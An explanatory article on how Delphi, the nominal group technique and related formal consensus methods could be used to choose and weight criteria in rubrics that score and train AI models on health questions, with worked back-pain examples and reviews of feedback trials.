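# Delphi and other formal consensus methods for choosing the criteria in AI rubrics

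## How rubrics train AI models, and who decides what goes in them

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer to an open-ended question. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark every student's essay by the same standard. AI developers now use rubrics to test, and increasingly to train, language models on questions that have no answer key, such as what to tell a worried patient or how to summarize a field of research. In medicine, the criteria usually come from physicians. Physicians often disagree about what a good answer contains, so a model trained on one physician's rubric may learn that physician's preferences along with the medicine.

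For decades, writers of clinical guidelines have also had to turn divided expert opinion into a list. Many use formal consensus methods, which set in advance how experts propose, rate, discuss and accept items. How useful these methods could be for AI rubrics depends on how a rubric works and how much a single criterion can matter.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics vary in detail. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a rubric holistic if it gives one overall verdict and analytic if it scores several qualities separately. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no propositions, so the grader decides only whether an answer meets each one, not how well. The best-known health rubrics are atomic, so each of their criteria is a single checkable statement.

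In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, to audit the health summaries at the top of Google's search results. They quote one HealthBench criterion that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that takes away 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. Criteria are worth from −10 to +10 points. In the 3,611 questions they selected, about 30% of the criteria described something a good answer should avoid.

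The grader is the person or model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Training requires so many of these decisions that the grader is nearly always a language model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) print their grader's instructions in *OPD Before RL*. The grader received the conversation, the answer and a numbered list of criteria with their points, and returned "true" or "false" for each criterion, without explanation. For a criterion with negative points, "true" meant that the answer had the fault described. If a criterion listed examples after "such as", the answer did not have to include all of them.

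Simple arithmetic turns those verdicts into a rubric reward, the score the model receives in training. Let *w* be the points attached to a criterion, and let *g* be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The reward for an answer is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

or, in words, the points earned divided by the positive points available. An answer that meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty scores 1. Penalties count in the top of the fraction and not in the bottom, so a bad enough answer can score below zero.

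Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the kind that scored higher. In their default setup, Wang and colleagues had the model write eight answers to every question, and the algorithm favored those that scored better than the rest of the group. Each complete answer receives a single number, which doesn't show which sentences earned it. Apart from technical terms such as a penalty for excessive length, that number is the model's only information about quality at this stage. Training therefore gives no credit for good advice that no criterion mentions, and it reinforces bad advice that a mistaken criterion rewards.

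### A worked example

In this example, a person who has had low back pain for two weeks asks whether they need a scan. One answer tells them to keep moving, and another tells them to start with ibuprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug. The five candidate criteria below, and their points, are illustrative. They don't come from a real benchmark and are not medical advice.

| | Criterion | Points | "Keep moving" answer | "Ibuprofen" answer |
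|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covers warning signs | 9 | met | met |
| B | Says a scan is usually not needed at first | 8 | met | met |
| C | Advises staying active | 5 | met | not met |
| D | Recommends an anti-inflammatory drug first | 5 | not met | met |
| E | Says to see a doctor within two weeks | 3 | not met | met |

The positive points add up to 30. The "keep moving" answer earns 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, for a reward of 0.73. The "ibuprofen" answer earns 9 + 8 + 5 + 3 = 25, for a reward of 0.83, so training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. If the rubric also deducted 6 points for suggesting an unsafe dose, and the "ibuprofen" answer had suggested one, its reward would fall to 19/30, or 0.63.

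Suppose a different physician wrote the rubric and left out D and E. This physician might think that a drug recommendation should wait until someone has asked about kidney disease or stomach ulcers, and that a fixed deadline would send too many people to the doctor for pain that was already easing. Without D and E, the rubric has only 22 positive points. The "keep moving" answer now scores 22/22, or 1, and the "ibuprofen" answer scores 17/22, or 0.77. The answers haven't changed, but training now pushes the model toward the "keep moving" answer instead of the "ibuprofen" answer.

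Real rubrics contain choices of this kind. In one HealthBench conversation, a user has a sore neck from leaning over a phone and wants to fix their posture. Among the criteria that Wang and colleagues reproduce for this conversation, one gives 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and another gives 6 points for advice to limit texting and make more phone calls. The stated reason is that calls involve less bending over the phone. This is sensible, but a second physician might well not have thought of it, or not have valued it at two-thirds of the main advice.

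### Who chooses the criteria now

In the simplest and cheapest arrangement, one expert alone writes the list of criteria for a question. A large benchmark can involve hundreds of physicians and still contain many lists that are mostly one physician's work. The 262 physicians who worked on OpenAI's HealthBench wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to the comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark. That is about 185 criteria per physician. The number of contributors does not show how many of them would have wanted any particular criterion.

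A small part of HealthBench instead uses shared "consensus" criteria, which apply across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 34 of them (some have identical wording, so there are 30 distinct texts). They cover topics such as sending people to emergency care and responding properly when the facts are uncertain. OpenAI says that two or more physicians validated this part of the benchmark. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes a training experiment that used this subset because criteria that physicians agree on should give a steadier reward. In the back pain example, criterion A could plausibly qualify as a shared criterion, since warning signs matter in many conversations, but D seems much less likely to qualify.

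Even there, the agreement covers only whether a criterion suits a conversation, as Kaul and Khurshid (2026) point out in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*. Physicians often disagree about whether a given answer meets the criterion. The criteria specific to one conversation have drawn sharper criticism. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people write and weight each HealthBench item without a transparent reason for ranking one above another, and without a formal link to the medical evidence. *GAPS* promotes a competing system that generates criteria automatically from guidelines, so it benefits from this criticism, but the neck-strain rubric suggests that the criticism has some merit.

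Many teams add a reviewer to check the criteria. For *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), a pilot with five clinical tasks and 184 criteria, clinicians wrote reference answers, derived the criteria from them and had colleagues review the result. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, a language model drafts each rubric from a real physician's reply. Physicians then revise the draft, removing items that merely echo that one reply, until they have no more changes to request. Either kind of review should catch errors and remove odd criteria, but it is probably less good at catching omissions, because a reviewer who starts from a finished list can reject a bad criterion more easily than notice a missing one.

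A third layer is a final adjudicator. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divided the work among physicians who wrote the criteria, three people who audited the evidence, and two independent reviewers who ruled on disputed items. Each criterion had to describe one expected or prohibited behavior, and any medical claim needed at least one traceable source. Weights had to reflect clinical importance and the harm an error could do. Physicians declared conflicts of interest, and anyone with a direct conflict stayed out of the final ruling on that criterion. These rules govern how a criterion is worded and what evidence supports it, but they don't show how many clinicians would want it in the rubric.

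OpenAI also moved toward layered review with HealthBench Professional, which Hicks and colleagues released in 2026. It contains 525 conversations between clinicians and a model, with criteria that physicians developed for each case. Becker's reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that the benchmark uses "multi-level physician scoring". The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) ran eight models on a shortlist of health benchmarks and reported in *InclusionMed* that HealthBench Professional separated the models well enough to keep, while its predecessor, HealthBench, no longer did.

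Kaul and Khurshid examined the sources of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional. They traced about 86% of those that concern clinical facts or decisions directly to a passage in a guideline or a similar authoritative document. In everyday practice, physicians follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, according to the large studies they cite. Some of that gap reflects physicians who are out of date, but some may reflect judgment about particular patients that never makes it into a rubric. Either way, much of a health rubric already depends on how guideline panels reached agreement. Where no guideline settles the matter, the rubric's writers and reviewers have to decide for themselves, and experts seem most likely to disagree about those criteria.

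### Why guideline developers adopted formal methods

Guideline developers need expert opinion partly because trials leave many patients out and so don't answer every question. Kaul and Khurshid, who want medical AI to rely far more on trial results, acknowledge that highly artificial entry criteria can limit how well a result applies to people outside the trial. A trial also measures an average effect, which may not hold for an individual patient. Someone, usually an expert, has to judge whether a finding in otherwise healthy adults applies to a woman of 80 who takes six other medicines.

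Experts differ, however, even on tasks that look more objective than writing advice. Borgohain and Mariathas collect some of the evidence. Pathologists who interpreted breast biopsies reached 75% concordance overall, but only 48% on borderline cases of atypia, cells that look abnormal without being clearly cancerous. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians in those trials were applying written diagnostic criteria, whereas a physician writing a rubric has to come up with the criteria.

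Several experts can choose a rubric's criteria by talking until they agree, a method called informal consensus. Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues (1998), in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, reviewed 177 articles for Britain's National Health Service. They warned that members' status can affect both how much they contribute and how much influence they have, and advised guideline groups to counteract this, although they rated the supporting research as limited. If a senior surgeon speaks first and at length, for example, a junior family doctor may keep a good objection to herself, and the minutes will then record an agreement that not every member shared.

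Murphy and colleagues found firmer evidence that a panel's membership affects its recommendations. Specialists tend to favor the treatments they know best, so the mix of specialties matters, and leaving out people with extreme views can markedly change a guideline's content. In an informal committee, both can happen without anyone intending it. The chair may invite colleagues from the same department or stop consulting a member who keeps objecting, and the finished document won't mention either.

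Under the review's definition, a method is formal if its structure, process and output are explicit from the outset. The organizers decide beforehand who may propose an item, whether members rate it privately, what feedback they see and how much agreement an item needs to be included. For the back pain rubric, a panel would rate all five criteria under a rule its members had accepted before anyone knew whether E would pass. The author-and-adjudicator arrangement only includes or excludes E, whereas a formal panel can also publish the spread of its ratings, as Murphy and colleagues recommend, so that a developer can tell a criterion everyone wanted from one that barely passed.

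Formal consensus methods do not make the accepted items correct. Kaul and Khurshid write that "agreement has no strict relationship with the truth," though they add that a majority view usually has a lower average error than the typical individual's. Experts on a panel can share a mistake, and even a well-run procedure will then reproduce it. The case for formal methods is only that they limit some known distortions and leave a record that outsiders can check.

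Three formal methods matter most for writing rubrics:

- In the Delphi method, experts who usually never meet rate a list of items anonymously over several rounds, and see the group's results before each new round.
- In the nominal group technique (NGT), members of a single structured meeting write down ideas alone, list them in turn, discuss them and then vote privately.
- In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method (RAM), experts rate each item privately on a scale of 1 to 9, meet to discuss the ratings and then rate again, under rules designed to detect disagreement without forcing the panel to resolve it.

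## The Delphi method: anonymous rating over several rounds

The Delphi method began as a way to forecast how technology would change war. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, conceived the project in 1948 and later named it Project Delphi. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) recount in *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* that RAND's researchers had too little evidence and wanted reliable expert judgment to use in its place. For national security reasons, RAND kept the early work in its own reports. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer did not publish the first journal article until 1963. It described an experiment from the early 1950s in which they asked experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount.

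Medicine adopted the method late and then used it more than any other field. Khodyakov and colleagues found no Delphi articles in medical journals from the 1960s, but medical journals had published 65% of the 19,831 Delphi articles that appeared by May 2022. Much of the best research on the method comes from developing core outcome sets, a medical task that resembles writing a rubric. A core outcome set is the minimum list of results, such as survival or pain, that every trial for a given condition should measure. Its developers must cut dozens of candidates to a shorter list that both doctors and patients will accept. A review cited in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (Fish, MacLennan and colleagues, 2020) found that 77% of the core outcome set studies published in 2018 included a Delphi survey.

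Events eventually show whether a forecast like RAND's was right. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) points out that a core outcome set has no correct answer to compare it with. Many rubric criteria don't have one either. In these cases the panel's agreement is the only result, so a lot depends on how the organizers produce and measure it.

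### How a Delphi works

Suppose a developer asks 20 physicians to choose the criteria for the back pain rubric. In a classic Delphi, the first questionnaire is open-ended, and each physician writes down what a good answer should contain without seeing anyone else's ideas. The organizers merge duplicates and turn the ideas into items to rate, here criteria A to E. Many organizers now skip the open round and build the list from published research and interviews, often with a box where panelists can propose additions.

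The panel then rates the items privately. Health studies often use a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means not important, 4 to 6 important but not critical, and 7 to 9 critically important. Some also offer an "unable to score" option so that panelists don't have to guess about matters outside their field.

Before the second rating, each physician usually sees their own earlier score next to a summary of the group's scores, such as an average or a chart of how many people chose each number. A fuller version also includes the reasons physicians gave for their scores. A physician who gave D a 5 might learn that nine of the 20 rated it 7 or higher, and might read one comment that the drug relieves pain early and another that it can harm people with kidney disease. Nobody learns who wrote each comment, so the writer's status doesn't give it extra weight. However, this anonymity also prevents physicians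 from questioning each other directly, as they could in a meeting.

In practice, experts often receive little feedback. In one of the reviews collected in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, 9% of the studies gave the experts no feedback. When authors described their feedback, it was most often statistics without reasons.

The physicians then rate the items again and may keep or change their scores. Organizers can stop after a preset number of rounds, usually two or three, or once the panel agrees on enough items. They can also stop when the ratings stop changing, though the panel may still be divided at that point. Any remaining disagreement is also a finding.

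These are invented ratings for the five criteria. Each cell gives the number of physicians who rated the criterion low (1 to 3), in the middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 9).

| | Criterion | Round 1: low / middle / high | Round 2: low / middle / high | High in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covers warning signs | 0 / 2 / 18 | 0 / 1 / 19 | 95% |
| B | Says a scan is usually not needed at first | 1 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 3 / 17 | 85% |
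| C | Advises staying active | 1 / 6 / 13 | 1 / 4 / 15 | 75% |
| D | Recommends an anti-inflammatory drug first | 6 / 5 / 9 | 5 / 1 / 14 | 70% |
| E | Says to see a doctor within two weeks | 5 / 8 / 7 | 4 / 10 / 6 | 30% |

### The threshold decides the list

The organizers still need a rule for turning these ratings into a list. One common rule accepts an item if at least 70% of the panel rates it 7 to 9. Another asks for 80%. Many developers of core outcome sets, including Brookes and colleagues, use the 70% rule but also require that fewer than 15% of the panel rate the item 1 to 3, which keeps out items that a sizable minority rejects. With the points from the original rubric, the three rules give the two answers to the back pain question these rewards:

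| Rule | Accepted criteria | "Keep moving" answer | "Ibuprofen" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70% rate it high | A, B, C, D | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| At least 70% rate it high and under 15% rate it low | A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| At least 80% rate it high | A, B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The physicians gave the same ratings in every row. Under the plain 70% rule, the two answers tie. If the organizers add the limit on low ratings, D drops out because a quarter of the panel rated it 3 or below. Training then favors the "keep moving" answer. Under the 80% rule, C drops out too, and the rubric gives both answers the same score. A strict threshold keeps one faction's preferences out of a rubric, but it can also leave only the criteria that nearly every answer already meets.

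Researchers don't agree on how to define consensus, and some don't state a definition. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 aimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 more recent studies, all of which had to state a definition to be included. About 81% used some form of percentage agreement. The most common cutoffs were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49), but cutoffs ranged from 40% to 100%.

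The rating scale matters about as much as the cutoff. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020) asked 87 German patients awaiting a knee replacement to rate the same 19 treatment goals on three scales. With a 75% cutoff, 14 goals passed on the three-point scale, 6 on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale. With a 90% cutoff, the numbers were 4, 0 and 11.

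The results differed partly because a rating of 7, 8 or 9 counted toward agreement on the nine-point scale, whereas only "very important" did on the five-point scale. A patient who thought muscle strength mattered a good deal could easily choose 7 on one scale and "somewhat important" on the other. Strength passed the 75% threshold with 93% on the nine-point scale and failed with 61% on the five-point scale. These patients received no feedback between surveys, so the exact numbers may not carry over to physicians, but the choice of which ratings count as agreement would matter for any panel. To interpret a report that 75% agreed, readers need to know what that choice was.

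The remedy is to fix the scale and the threshold before anyone rates. Otherwise, organizers who want D in the rubric can look at the second-round ratings and find reasons to prefer the plain 70% rule. For this reason, Lange and colleagues support calls for researchers to register their analysis plans in advance. A developer could also publish the list under two or three thresholds, which takes little extra work and shows which criteria depend on the choice of threshold.

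### Drift toward the group

Ratings usually move closer together between rounds. Murphy and colleagues considered this well established, but found it unclear whether the group's decision becomes more accurate. Physicians may converge because they learned something from the feedback or because they don't want to stand out, and the final ratings look the same in both cases.

Fish and colleagues asked participants in three Delphi surveys on cancer why they had changed their scores. Of the roughly 2,070 reasons they could classify, 23% were about having had time to reflect, and 21% were about what the researchers call vicarious thinking, which means trying to see an item's importance from someone else's position. In about two-thirds of the vicarious thinking cases, or 14% of all reasons, people said that other participants' scores had influenced them. The true share is probably higher, since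 people don't always notice that they are conforming and may not like to admit it. Many participants gave no reason.

There is also experimental evidence of conformity. Schifano and Niederberger describe work in which Barrios and colleagues varied the level of agreement shown to participants. People were more likely to move toward the group when they saw agreement above 75%. Below that level, some appeared to vote deliberately against the emerging consensus. Telling a panel how close an item is to the threshold may therefore encourage tactical voting.

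Participants change some of their ratings between rounds for reasons unrelated to the group. In Lange and colleagues' study, patients rated the same goals again within two weeks without seeing anyone else's answers, and 32% of their ratings on the nine-point scale changed. Most of these changes were small, since only 9% of ratings changed when the researchers collapsed the scale into low, middle and high. In most of the groups that Brookes and colleagues studied, participants who received feedback changed their scores on about half the items. The two studies asked different people about different things, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure the effect of feedback, but a fair part of what looks like persuasion in a Delphi may be ordinary inconsistency.

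### Trials of feedback

If feedback moves ratings, it matters whose ratings people see. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, explains that a single average for the whole panel hides differences between groups and lets the larger group dominate. Suppose a panel has 15 orthopedic surgeons, who all rate an item 8, and five family doctors, who all rate it 3. The item passes a 70% rule because 75% of the panel rated it 8, and the average of 6.75 doesn't show that all the family doctors rejected it.

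Brookes and colleagues tested an alternative in three randomized trials, each inside a real Delphi survey. The surveys covered colorectal cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and esophageal cancer surgery. Patients and health professionals rated between 34 and 93 items. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned half of each group to see only their own group's scores and half to see both groups' scores side by side. Between about 165 and 260 people completed each survey.

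In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues (2018) ran a similar trial with 79 outcomes for prostate cancer. They added a third arm, in which participants saw one summary of everyone's ratings pooled together. The table shows the percentage of items on which patients and professionals agreed, after the second round, whether to keep or drop the item.

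| Survey | Saw own group's scores | Saw both groups' scores separately | Saw pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer (Brookes) | 65% | 74% | not tested |
| Breast reconstruction (Brookes) | 82% | 94% | not tested |
| Esophageal cancer (Brookes) | 65% | 78% | not tested |
| Prostate cancer (MacLennan) | 92% | 90% | 87% |

Agreement was higher in all three of Brookes and colleagues' surveys when people saw both groups' scores. The gain was only four items out of 46 in the colorectal survey and four out of 34 in the breast survey. The esophageal comparison is weaker because the two arms received different questionnaires, so the percentages are based on 29 items in one arm and 51 in the other.

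In the colorectal survey, patients and professionals jointly kept 10 items whichever feedback they saw. The extra agreement came from items that both groups dropped, which rose from 20 to 24. Among patients who saw the professionals' lower scores for passing blood, 55% called it essential, compared with 79% of those who saw only other patients' scores. Anyone who agrees with the patients that passing blood is essential will not consider this change an improvement.

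MacLennan and colleagues found no meaningful difference between their three kinds of feedback. They suggest this was because patients and professionals already agreed on 84% to 91% of outcomes in the first round, leaving little to reconcile. That is plausible, but the trial was also small, with only about 15 professionals in each arm. Together, the two sets of trials support showing each group's scores separately when the groups' first ratings differ widely. For a health rubric, those groups might be specialists, family doctors and patients.

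But better feedback may not produce a shorter list. Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, tried to help a panel prioritize 97 items for an international registry of obesity surgery. One group received the usual feedback, and the other also saw the five top-rated items in each section. The extra information made little difference. Under a 70% rule, the list grew from 58 items to 70 in the first group and from 53 to 66 in the second. A later consensus meeting reduced the list to 12.

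The researchers suspect that panelists concentrated on agreeing and neglected to choose. A rating scale allows this because even a conscientious physician can give nearly everything an 8. In the back pain example, too, only A and B passed the 70% rule in round 1, but C and D also passed in round 2. A developer who wants a rubric of ten criteria will probably need another step that forces the panel to choose, such as ranking or a fixed number of votes.

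### Who leaves, and who writes the items

People also drop out between rounds. In the three surveys that Fish and colleagues studied, between 9% and 31% of participants didn't complete the second round, and in Chalmers and colleagues' survey more than half didn't. Brookes and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave, so dropout may bias the results as well as make them less precise.

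The effect on a list can be large. Suppose four of the five physicians who rated D low had not answered the second questionnaire. D would then have 14 high ratings out of 16, or 88%, and only one low rating. It would pass all three of the rules above, although nobody had changed their mind.

MacLennan and colleagues checked for this and found that people who dropped out had given an average score of 6.0, close to the 5.8 of those who stayed. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who disagrees with the panel on every item can still have an ordinary average if they rate half the items too high and half too low. A better check is to compare the dropouts' first-round ratings with the group's item by item. Organizers can also recalculate the final list with the dropouts' last known ratings included, and look closely at any criterion this adds or removes.

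Much of the organizers' influence comes before the first rating. *Quality indicators for safe and effective medication use in long-term care facilities* (Gutteridge, Javanparast and colleagues, 2026) began with 504 possible measures of how well Australian nursing homes manage medicines. The project team reduced these to 51 before its 25 experts rated any. It removed duplicates, measures that the country already tracks and measures it considered impractical, and it dropped or merged others after internal ratings and two workshops. The experts' suggestions led to seven more, and 17 of the resulting 58 made the final list.

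Some cutting of this sort is unavoidable, since nobody can rate 504 items with care. Gutteridge and colleagues describe each stage, so readers can see how much the team decided. They also asked about importance and feasibility separately. This was useful because 45 of the 58 measures scored well on importance, but only 27 scored well on whether nursing homes could realistically collect the data. A rubric panel could likewise rate separately whether a criterion matters and whether a grader could tell if an answer meets it.

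Schifano and Niederberger summarize experiments in which longer and more abstract statements drew more moderate ratings, so a wordy criterion could miss a threshold that a concise one would pass. Question order can also shift ratings, which is a reason to shuffle the items for each panelist. An open first round helps keep the list from reflecting only the organizers' ideas, provided the organizers report what they did with the suggestions.

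### Sackman's critique and the reporting standards

Delphi's harshest early critic was Harold Sackman, a psychologist from RAND itself. In *Delphi Critique* (1975), he argued that the method ignored accepted standards for designing questionnaires and choosing respondents, and that its users rarely tested whether a second panel would give the same answers. He thought anonymity let experts avoid answering for their opinions, and repeated feedback pressed them into agreement they might not have reached in open debate. He wanted people to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had shown that it worked.

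Two replies appeared the same year in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that they didn't discredit the method. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman was wrong to judge Delphi as a scientific measuring instrument, because it was a way to draw out considered judgment on problems for which there were no better tools.

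Both replies have some merit, but neither helps a rubric developer much. Goldschmidt's works only if readers can tell a good Delphi from a bad one, which requires detailed reporting. Coates's is harder to apply to a reward, because training uses the panel's list as a measurement even if the panel didn't mean it as one. The later trials also support part of Sackman's complaint, since they show that feedback can change which items the panel keeps.

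Two reporting standards from 2024 are meant to help readers tell good studies from bad. One of them, ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document), covers all the formal consensus methods used in biomedical research. Its developers began with a systematic review, *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology* (van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues, 2022), then held a Delphi and meetings to produce a 35-item checklist. Under the checklist, authors should explain how they chose the panel and the candidate items, what information panelists received, how anonymous the voting was, and how and when they defined consensus. They should also report each round's results, including dropped or changed items, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.

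DELPHISTAR applies only to Delphi studies, in the social sciences as well as in health. It has 38 items, more than half about methods. Authors should say which variant of Delphi they used and why, how they identified experts, how they built and revised the questionnaire, what feedback they gave, and why they stopped. This list also came from a Delphi, in which 38 of 65 candidate items met a 75% threshold.

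The review by Schifano and Niederberger, who both worked on DELPHISTAR, shows why reporting standards are needed. They screened 490 articles and had to exclude 194 because they couldn't tell whether the researchers had run a true Delphi or how they had determined consensus. Neither standard requires a particular threshold or panel size, so a team can comply and still run a weak study. But compliance lets an outsider recalculate the back pain list under another rule, or notice that four skeptics were missing after round 1.

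### What a Korean panel could not agree on

A recent Delphi about AI in medicine shows what tends to fall below a threshold. Sul and Kim (2025), in *Consensus on the Potential of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, recruited 20 Korean experts in 2024, of whom 16 completed both rounds. The panel rated 84 statements on a five-point scale, and 52 met the study's criteria for validity:

| Topic | Statements rated | Met the criteria |
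|---|---|---|
| Possible uses | 15 | 14 |
| Benefits | 13 | 10 |
| Risks | 21 | 5 |
| Requirements for reliability | 14 | 13 |
| Requirements for safe use | 21 | 10 |

Each statement had to pass three tests. The first was the content validity ratio. If *n* of the *N* panelists rate a statement 4 or 5, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

It equals 1 if everyone supports the statement, 0 if exactly half do, and less than 0 if most don't. Sul and Kim required at least 0.49, which means at least 12 of the 16 panelists, or 75%, had to support the statement. The other two tests measured spread, using the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile ratings. Half of that gap could be no more than 0.5, and the gap divided by the median rating could be no more than 0.25.

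A statement could therefore fail for different reasons. Using language models to help sort patients by urgency had enough supporters, but the ratings were too spread out. "Misdiagnosis due to inaccurate results" failed the first test because at most half the panel rated it 4 or 5 as a risk. The same experts put misinformation from hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, at the top of their list of risks. Hallucination could itself cause a misdiagnosis, so the difference may be partly due to how the statements were worded.

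The study's design may also have contributed to the disagreement about risks. In the first round, the researchers asked open questions about uses, benefits and risks, so the panel rated the resulting statements only once and had no earlier scores to reconsider. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel also rated the possible uses only once, and 14 of 15 passed. The panelists' backgrounds may have played a part too. Of the 17 people who answered the first round, 10 were AI researchers or developers and four were health professionals, and Sul and Kim suggest that differing familiarity with AI and tolerance for risk contributed.

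These statements are about the technology in general, so they are not rubric criteria. But a developer who ran a similar panel on a health rubric and kept only what passed could end up with many criteria about being useful and few about avoiding harm. The 16 risks that failed would be missing from the list, and readers could not tell which ones the panel had rejected and which it had disagreed about.

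## The nominal group technique: proposing and ranking criteria in one meeting

Unlike Delphi, the nominal group technique (NGT) lets experts talk face to face, but only at set stages of the meeting. The management researchers André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven published it in 1971 as a better way to run a committee. It is called "nominal" because participants begin by writing in silence at the same table, when they are a group in name only.

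According to Murphy and colleagues, Delbecq and Van de Ven complained that people in ordinary meetings keep half-formed ideas to themselves, and that the group often fixes on something raised early and never explores the rest of the problem. Boje and Murnighan explain in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (1978) that the nominal group technique borrowed from individual brainstorming. It was meant to help a group think of more options and to make its members feel committed to the result.

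### The steps

A nominal group usually tackles one or two questions, which members receive in advance. McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, describe the stages and how long they take:

1. Members write down ideas alone for up to 20 minutes. Nobody can leave the thinking to others, and nobody has to wait for a talkative colleague to finish.
2. The facilitator asks each member in turn for one idea and writes it on a board word for word, and keeps going around until the ideas run out. Nobody may comment yet, so a tentative idea reaches the board before anyone can criticize it. Members can add ideas that occur to them while they listen.
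3. The group discusses each idea in turn, mainly to make sure that everyone understands it, and merges duplicates if all members agree. Going through the whole list keeps the first idea, or the loudest member's, from using up the meeting.
4. Each member privately ranks or rates the ideas. Often members pick their top five and give 5 points to the most important. A junior member can vote against a senior one's favorite without anyone knowing.
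5. The facilitator adds up the points and shows the group the totals, so the result doesn't depend on a chair's impression of the mood. Some groups then discuss the totals and vote again.

The second and third steps can take half an hour each, and McMillan and colleagues cite one team that limited a single question to two hours. The explanations of what each step is for come largely from the inventors' reasoning. Murphy and colleagues found that most experiments on NGT did not test whether the steps changed how people behaved toward each other.

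### Seven people rank eight criteria

Suppose a developer invites two family doctors, an orthopedic surgeon, an emergency physician, a physiotherapist, a pharmacist and a patient to say what a good answer to the back pain question should contain. They first suggest criteria A to E. Then the pharmacist suggests that the answer say who should avoid anti-inflammatory drugs (F). The physiotherapist wants it to mention that most such pain eases within weeks (G), and the patient wants tips on sleeping and working in the meantime (H). A doctor writing alone might not have thought of these last three, but might have accepted them if someone had suggested them.

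Each member then picks five criteria. If member *i* puts criterion *j* in position *r* (from 1 for the most important to 5), the criterion earns 6 − *r* points from that member, and its total is

$$S_j = \sum_{i\ \text{chose}\ j} (6 - r_{ij})$$

These ballots are invented. The points are in the same order as the members above, and a dash means that a member left the criterion out.

| | Criterion | Points from each member | Total | Members who chose it |
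|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covers warning signs | 5, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 3 | 31 | 7 |
| B | Says a scan is usually not needed at first | 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 21 | 7 |
| C | Advises staying active | 3, 3, 2, –, 5, 2, – | 15 | 5 |
| D | Recommends an anti-inflammatory drug first | –, –, 5, 4, –, –, 5 | 14 | 3 |
| F | Says who should avoid these drugs | 2, 1, –, 1, –, 4, – | 8 | 4 |
| G | Says most such pain eases within weeks | 1, 2, –, –, 2, 1, 2 | 8 | 5 |
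| H | Gives tips on sleeping and working | –, –, –, –, 1, –, 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | Says to see a doctor within two weeks | –, –, 1, 2, –, –, – | 3 | 2 |

If the developer keeps the four criteria with the most points, the rubric includes D, and the "keep moving" and "ibuprofen" answers tie, as they did under the plain 70% rule. If the developer keeps the four criteria that the most members chose, G replaces D. The "keep moving" answer then earns the higher reward, as long as both answers do equally well on G.

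Four of the seven members left D out. They may think it a reasonable sixth choice or a dangerous one, but their ballots would be the same either way because a ranking doesn't record objections. A University of Kentucky guide, adapted from the inventors' own handbook, recommends publishing each item's total alongside the number of people who voted for it, which would at least show that D's support was narrow. The facilitator could also ask everyone to rate the leading criteria privately from 1 to 9, so that strong objections to D would show up as low ratings.

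No counting rule would avoid the choice between these two lists. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short set of reasonable fairness requirements at once. Murphy and colleagues, who cite this result, add that members can trade votes for each other's favorites. As in a Delphi, the developer should choose the rule beforehand. The totals also make poor reward weights. A has about ten times as many points as E mostly because members could choose only five items, not because anyone judged it ten times as important.

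### Experiments on nominal, Delphi and ordinary groups

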